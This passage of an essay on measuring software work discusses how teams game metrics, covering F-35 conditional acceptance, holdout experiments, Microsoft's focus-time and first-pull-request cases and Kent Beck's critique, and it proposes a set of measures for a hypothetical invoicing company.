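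The F-35 programme shows what such a check can achieve and how it can weaken. The US military at first refused aircraft without the finished TR-3 upgrade, so Lockheed parked them at its own sites. In July 2024 the programme began to accept aircraft that could not yet fight, but withheld about $5 million per aircraft. It will release part of the money when Lockheed meets conditions such as showing that the weapons work. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of these aircraft, which the military was using for training.

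Conditional acceptance was arguably better than either alternative. Refusing the aircraft would have left more than a hundred of them at the factory, and accepting them without conditions would have removed a reason to finish the job. But GAO also found that of 830 major departures from the contract's specifications, 475 were still open in March 2025, and some had been open for 15 years. The programme's database did not include their risks, their costs or the time needed to fix them. Officials told GAO that most were low risk but could not provide data to support this.

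The invoicing company could avoid a small version of this problem by giving every exception an owner and an expiry date. If nobody has fixed the fault by that date, the feature counts as unfinished again.

### Looking back after release

A review some months after release addresses the problem of teams moving on without finding out whether their work helped. The most reliable way to find out is a holdout, in which a random group of users keeps the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Engineers must then maintain both versions, and the users in the holdout wait longer for any improvement.

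At least seven online platforms have run single-feature experiments for three months or more, according to Sigerson and colleagues. In an experiment on the number of ads at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Companies tend to reserve long experiments for important changes and to end those with dramatic results early, so existing long experiments are an unreliable guide to ordinary features.

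The invoicing company has too few customers to test ten features separately, but it could test one it expects to have a large effect. Suppose it switches on reminders for a random 150 of its 300 firms, and the change in a firm's average wait has a standard deviation of 15 days. The company would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-day improvement, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a two-day one. Failing to find an effect would therefore be weak evidence against the feature, unless the company had expected a large effect.

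Teams can game reviews too. A team whose reputation depends on the result may afterwards choose whichever comparison looks best. Writing down the forecast and the comparison before release makes this harder.

### Can gaming do good?

Houck and colleagues make the unusual claim that a company can choose measures so that gaming them is beneficial. One of EngThrive's measures is how quickly a new developer submits a first pull request (a proposed code change for colleagues to review). A Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers gamed it by giving new hires a trivial change to submit. The time to a first pull request improved by 30%, and these new hires submitted 23% more pull requests than a control group over their first twelve months.

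Interviews suggested that this worked because even a trivial change required most of the useful work. To submit one, new developers had to set up their computers, learn the tools and find out how the team reviewed code.

The evidence is weaker than the explanation, because a higher count of pull requests shows only more activity, which Houck and colleagues warn against treating as value. They also do not explain how they formed the control group, so the new hires in the experiment may have differed from the rest in some other way.

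EngThrive's general rule is that a measure is suitable if people can improve it by doing the right thing. This is too permissive, because people can improve most measures in both good and bad ways, and under pressure they may choose whichever is easier. For example, a team can improve EngThrive's own quality measure, the number of pull requests per incident, by preventing faults, but also by splitting its work into more pull requests or by not recording incidents.

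A stricter test is to imagine the laziest way to raise the number and ask whether the company would want everyone to do it. First-day code changes by new hires pass this test until every new hire makes one, at which point the measure no longer distinguishes good preparation from bad. Feature counts fail it. A monthly customer visit for each developer would probably pass, since even an uninterested developer would see how a customer uses the software.

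Kent Beck, the programmer behind the development method Extreme Programming, is much more pessimistic. He argues that gaming begins as soon as metrics have consequences, and is hard to catch because people try to hide it. Departments also stop helping each other if one can look good only by making another look worse. In a later interview, *Developer Productivity Metrics*, he adds that the damage goes beyond bad data because "people degrade the system to produce the number."

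Abi Noda, whose company DX sells such metrics and paid Beck for the interview, agreed about the danger. He argued that measures of speed, effectiveness, quality and impact can balance one another if companies do not apply counts of output to individuals. Beck would rather have executives listen regularly to a varied group of people who do the work, and use data alongside what they hear. This takes a lot of an executive's time and can still fail, as the minister responsible for Ajax found after five reassuring conversations. Beck does accept that a finance director needs to know whether engineering is worth its cost.

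Another Microsoft case counts somewhat against him. In late 2025, leaders of an organisation with thousands of developers set a target of at least 25 hours a week of focus time, or uninterrupted work, for the fifth of developers who had the least. They reviewed progress every two weeks. Within eight weeks, average focus time rose by 2.1 hours a week, twice as much as in a control group, and "bad days" full of interruptions and technical trouble fell by 25%.

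About half of that fall came from focus time, which is part of the bad-day score, and eight weeks may be too short for people to start gaming the measure. Still, the measure did not obviously collapse, even though the target had consequences. The easiest way to gain focus time is to decline meetings, which is largely what the leaders wanted. Beck's warning seems right for measures with a harmful shortcut, but too strong as a rule about all measures.

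### A better set for the invoicing team

The invoicing company could keep 30 June as its release date, because its sales staff need one, and stop counting features. It could then use the following measures and rules:

| Measure or rule | How the company uses it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for payment, with reminders on for a random half of the firms that were customers in January | To decide in December what to build, change or remove, with no bonus attached | It is slow and detects only large effects. |
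| Share of overdue invoices that get a reminder | The team checks it every week for early signs of trouble. | The team could raise it by making reminders hard to switch off. |
| Wrong reminders, and complaints from the firms' own customers | As guardrails: a clear rise stops the release from reaching more firms. | Many annoyed people never complain. |
| A trial of 300 reminders, run by support staff | Support staff decide whether the reminders are ready. | It can miss rare faults. |
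| Release by 30 June | Next year's budget falls by 3,000 dollars for each week of delay. | The team still gains a little by hurrying. |

Using only firms that were customers in January stops the team from shortening the average wait by recruiting firms whose customers already pay promptly.

Postponing the two minor features loses the least value, and the team can now do that on 16 June without losing any of its budget.

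The trial would catch a common fault but not a rare one. If 300 reminders go out without an error, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one error about 95% of the time. But if the firms send 5,000 reminders a month, a 1% error rate would still mean 50 wrong ones a month, so the company should release the reminders to a few firms first.

A larger weakness is that the wait for payment is itself a proxy for what small firms want. Suppose the team finds that daily reminders bring in money two days sooner than weekly ones. A firm that bills 240,000 dollars a year would have about 1,300 dollars more in the bank at any time, which saves it roughly 130 dollars a year if it borrows at 10%. If the daily reminders drive away one customer who spends 500 dollars a month, and the firm's profit margin is 20%, it loses 1,200 dollars a year in profit. The company might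 learn of this from the complaints, but it should also ask the firms during the December review.

The checks, the two versions and the review might take three weeks of a developer's time, enough to build three small features. Giving up those features is probably worthwhile, since most tested features fail to improve their metric. The company should also decide in December whether to keep each measure. Once nearly every overdue invoice gets a reminder, for example, the company can learn very little from tracking that share, and the team should stop looking at it every week.
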